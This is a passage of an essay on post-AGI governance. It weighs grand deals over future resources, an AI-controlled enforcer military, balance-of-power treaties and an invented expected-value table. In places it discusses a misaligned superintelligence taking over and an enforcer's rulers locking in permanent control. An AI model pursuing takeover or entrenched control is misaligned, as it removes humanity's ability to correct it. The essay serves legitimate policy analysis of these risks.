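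Its main example is a deal between the United States and China. Suppose each controls 10 units of resources and has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that the winner could take nearly everything. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If both governments care about the order of magnitude of what they get, the gamble is worth the same to them as a certain 100 units, the geometric mean of 10,000 and 1. An agreement to split the future equally would give each 5,000. Both would prefer the equal split as long as the American chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. The gain from a deal shrinks as it becomes clearer who will win, and once one side has won, it has no reason to negotiate.

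The result depends heavily on how the governments value resources. A government that valued every unit equally would expect an average of 5,000.5 units from the gamble and see no reason to accept 5,000 instead. People who want the whole universe to follow one ideology, or to contain as many happy lives as possible, may value resources this way. The fifty-fold gain disappears for them, though they might still want a deal to avoid a war.

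Forethought's paper adds an impartial argument for sharing control. If one party controlled everything, people would have nowhere to go to escape its mistakes. Even two systems would allow people to compare them and to trade according to what each values most. The paper extends this idea to private bargains. One person could agree to pay another if space resources become private property by 2060, or if extensive AI reflection leads to the conclusion that there are objective moral truths, and to be paid if not. Each would bet on the outcome in which they had more use for the money.

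The danger is that people will sign away the future before they understand it. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Faster change would make such mistakes more likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which a century of history is compressed into a decade and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

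The paper proposes three main safeguards. Before making a deal, people would have to pass a demanding test of whether they understood it. A future AI model that both sides had agreed on could void a deal that was foolish given what people knew when they signed it. And nobody could commit more than a limited share of their future resources, perhaps 10%. The cap is the most dependable safeguard because it limits the damage even if nobody recognises the mistake. But it also limits the gains, and a 10% cap on what states could promise would rule out the equal split between the United States and China.

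A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version of the paper, objects that more powerful parties have often broken deals they made when they were weaker. The paper offers several ways around this, including an AI enforcer. The two countries would jointly build an impartial military, controlled by AI systems bound to the terms of the deal and strong enough to deter either side from cheating. Its job would be far broader than stopping superintelligence, since it would have to defend a division of the universe's resources for as long as anybody wanted more than their share. Early bargains therefore give founders a reason to build an enforcer, but one designed to preserve the balance of power that exists on its first day.

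A temporary ban on superintelligence would make these bargains less urgent. Governments can strike them only until it becomes clear who will win the race, and a working ban stops the race. A fifty-year ban would give them that long to negotiate a division, provided that nothing else decided the outcome first. But the agreement to set up the enforcer also depends on the outcome being uncertain, because a country that already had a decisive lead would gain little by submitting to an enforcer.

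### When there is no outside

All these arguments compare the dangers of instability with an enforcer that works. Bostrom warns that if a singleton turns bad, the whole civilisation does too, and that "all the eggs are in one basket". Suppose that any government has a 10% chance of becoming a tyranny. In a world of 200 independent countries of equal size, about 10% of people would live under tyranny at any time. In a world with one government, the expected share is also 10%, because there is a 10% chance that everyone lives under tyranny. Over time, the averages differ only because countries can recover. A tyranny in one of 200 countries might last fifty years, while a world tyranny with error-corrected machines might last as long as the species.

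Recovery would be harder because both of Caplan's causes of change in communist regimes, the deaths of leaders and the sight of richer people abroad, would disappear. An AI enforcer would have no succession, and if it ruled every settlement, people would have no foreign societies to compare with their own. A narrow enforcer would let people compare many societies while it stayed narrow, but they could not see a better-governed enforcer elsewhere and demand the same.

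MacAskill thinks that people who become global dictators are more likely than most to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. A dictator would also never have to hear an opposing argument. If such a person captured the enforcer, the result could be worse than no future at all, so any calculation that treats an empty universe as the worst outcome is incomplete.

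### Doing without a permanent enforcer

People who find these dangers decisive need another way to keep the risk down, such as a balance between rival powers. In Forethought's paper on early agreements, two powers agree to grow in proportion, and each retaliates if the other starts to pull ahead. This works if they can observe each other's strength, if no single act of cheating can be decisive, and if both care enough about the future. Under the Soviet-American nuclear treaties, the two sides observed each other through satellites and inspections, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both stayed vulnerable. A rival power also gives people other institutions to admire or flee to. But one side might secretly acquire the technology to break away, and the balance would have to survive every such opportunity for as long as both powers lasted.

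If technology favoured defenders, peace would depend less on everyone's restraint. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches favoured defence only until somebody invented a way past them, but the advantage might last once society had made nearly every possible invention. If nobody could conquer a star system, no central power would be needed to prevent conquest. However, nobody could rescue its inhabitants either, so copies of Stalin could rule one undisturbed. The harm would be limited to that system, which is much better than having one bad enforcer over all of them, but the first owners of each system could keep it indefinitely.

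Treaties between equals are another possibility. *Law Following AI 3* describes a deal in which two leading nations refrain from racing to build AGI and share the economic gains, while others give up military AI in return for security guarantees. Forethought suggests renegotiating such agreements in stages, much as the 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after thirty years. But a fixed term revives the race, because each party wants to be the strongest when the term ends. If one party has grown much stronger by then, the new terms will reflect its strength.

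Two states could also bind themselves by each giving an AI system the authority to retaliate if the other cheated, even when retaliation no longer made sense, or to damage its own country if its own government broke the agreement. Each would have to let the other check that its system worked that way, which might be very hard. If they managed it, there would be two enforcers with a limited job instead of one that nobody could resist, and each country would still have an independent neighbour.

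The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests decoupling deliberation from competition. Today a society that stops to think or holds on to an inefficient value risks being outcompeted by one that doesn't. If AI systems were equally good at earning money and defending territory whatever values they served, a community could leave competition to its machines and take its time deciding what it wanted. Fewer values would die out merely because they made a society less competitive, so there would be less need to regulate which societies may grow. This addresses MacAskill's worry about cultural evolution better than his population limits do. Decoupling wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence or starting a war, so some restraint on weapons would still be necessary.

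None of these arrangements offers a guarantee as strong as the one claimed for an enforcer. They could still be the better choice, because a moderate chance of disaster may be preferable to a small chance of irreversible tyranny, depending on how large each chance is.

### A worked comparison

MacAskill's essay is part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series, which separates surviving (avoiding catastrophes such as extinction) from flourishing (how good the future is if people survive). He argues that flourishing deserves much more attention, because a surviving civilisation might achieve only a fraction of its potential value, and different futures under human control could differ enormously. Multiplying the chance of surviving by the value of the future if people survive gives a rough score for a policy, where 1 means certain survival and the best possible future.

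Suppose a permanent enforcer has a 20% chance of going wrong, in which case the future is worth nothing. If it works, humanity has a 99% chance of surviving and gets half the attainable value, because the ban rules out anything that requires superintelligence. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.40. Now suppose there is no enforcer and the risk falls by itself, so that humanity has a 60% chance of surviving and gets 80% of the value if it does. The expected value is 0.48, so building the enforcer would be a mistake. If the risk doesn't fall and the chance of surviving is only 4%, the expected value without an enforcer is about 0.03, and building one is much better.

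The figures are invented, but they make it possible to see what each assumption does:

| Change to the starting figures | Enforcer | No enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Survival without an enforcer is 4% | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| The enforcer preserves 80% of the value | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| The enforcer has only a 2% chance of going wrong | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| An enforcer that goes wrong scores −1 instead of 0 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
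| Survival without an enforcer is 4%, but an equally good civilisation has a 75% chance of replacing ours | 0.40 | 0.61 |

The chance of surviving without an enforcer matters most. The two policies are equally good when that chance is about 50%. At a risk of 20% a century, humanity has a 51% chance of getting through three perilous centuries and a 41% chance of getting through four. On these figures, the enforcer is worth having only if the time of perils lasts at least four centuries. The 4% figure corresponds to about fourteen such centuries.

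People who don't know whether the risk will fall by itself should weigh both possibilities rather than act on the likelier one. Suppose a world without an enforcer scores 0.48 if the risk falls and 0.03 if it doesn't. Somebody would need to be about 81% confident that it falls before that world scored better than the 0.40 with an enforcer. Thorstad's doubts about wisdom, wealth and space settlement make that much confidence hard to justify. The strongest argument for an enforcer in this comparison is that a wrong guess about the risk lowers the score far more than a wrong guess about the ban.

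The other rows show how fragile that case is. Making the enforcer almost perfectly reliable barely helps if half the value is still lost, whereas an enforcer that preserved 80% of the value would be the better choice even with its 20% chance of going wrong. Founders should therefore worry more about what the ban excludes than reliability arguments suggest, and a procedure for lifting the ban could be worth more than another layer of error correction. If a captured enforcer is worse than extinction, a modest risk of capture halves the score.

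The last row comes from MacAskill's essay. He thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would evolve to rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived, and about 50% likely that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe if nobody on Earth did. Together these give about a 75% chance of a replacement. If the replacement were as good as human civilisation on average, avoiding extinction would matter much less, and the enforcer would be the worse choice even if humanity had almost no chance without it. But the ban is meant to prevent a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence, which would probably build its own civilisation and leave no room for another species. How bad that would be depends on what the AI wanted, and MacAskill suspects that most people would think its civilisation worse than a human one. Anyone who thinks it would be nearly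 as good has little reason to want the ban.

The scores also change if the enforcer is temporary. Suppose it lasts three hundred years, with a 5% chance of going wrong in that time, a 95% chance that humanity survives overall, and 80% of the value, since people can build superintelligence once it ends. It then scores 0.72, more than either policy at the starting figures. The 95% is doubtful because it assumes that people use the three centuries to solve alignment, agree on how to share what follows, and make the world safe enough to do without the enforcer. If they didn't, and the old risk returned, a 4% chance of survival would lower the score to 0.03. The enforcer's rulers might also use the three centuries to reach lock-in escape velocity and never give up control.
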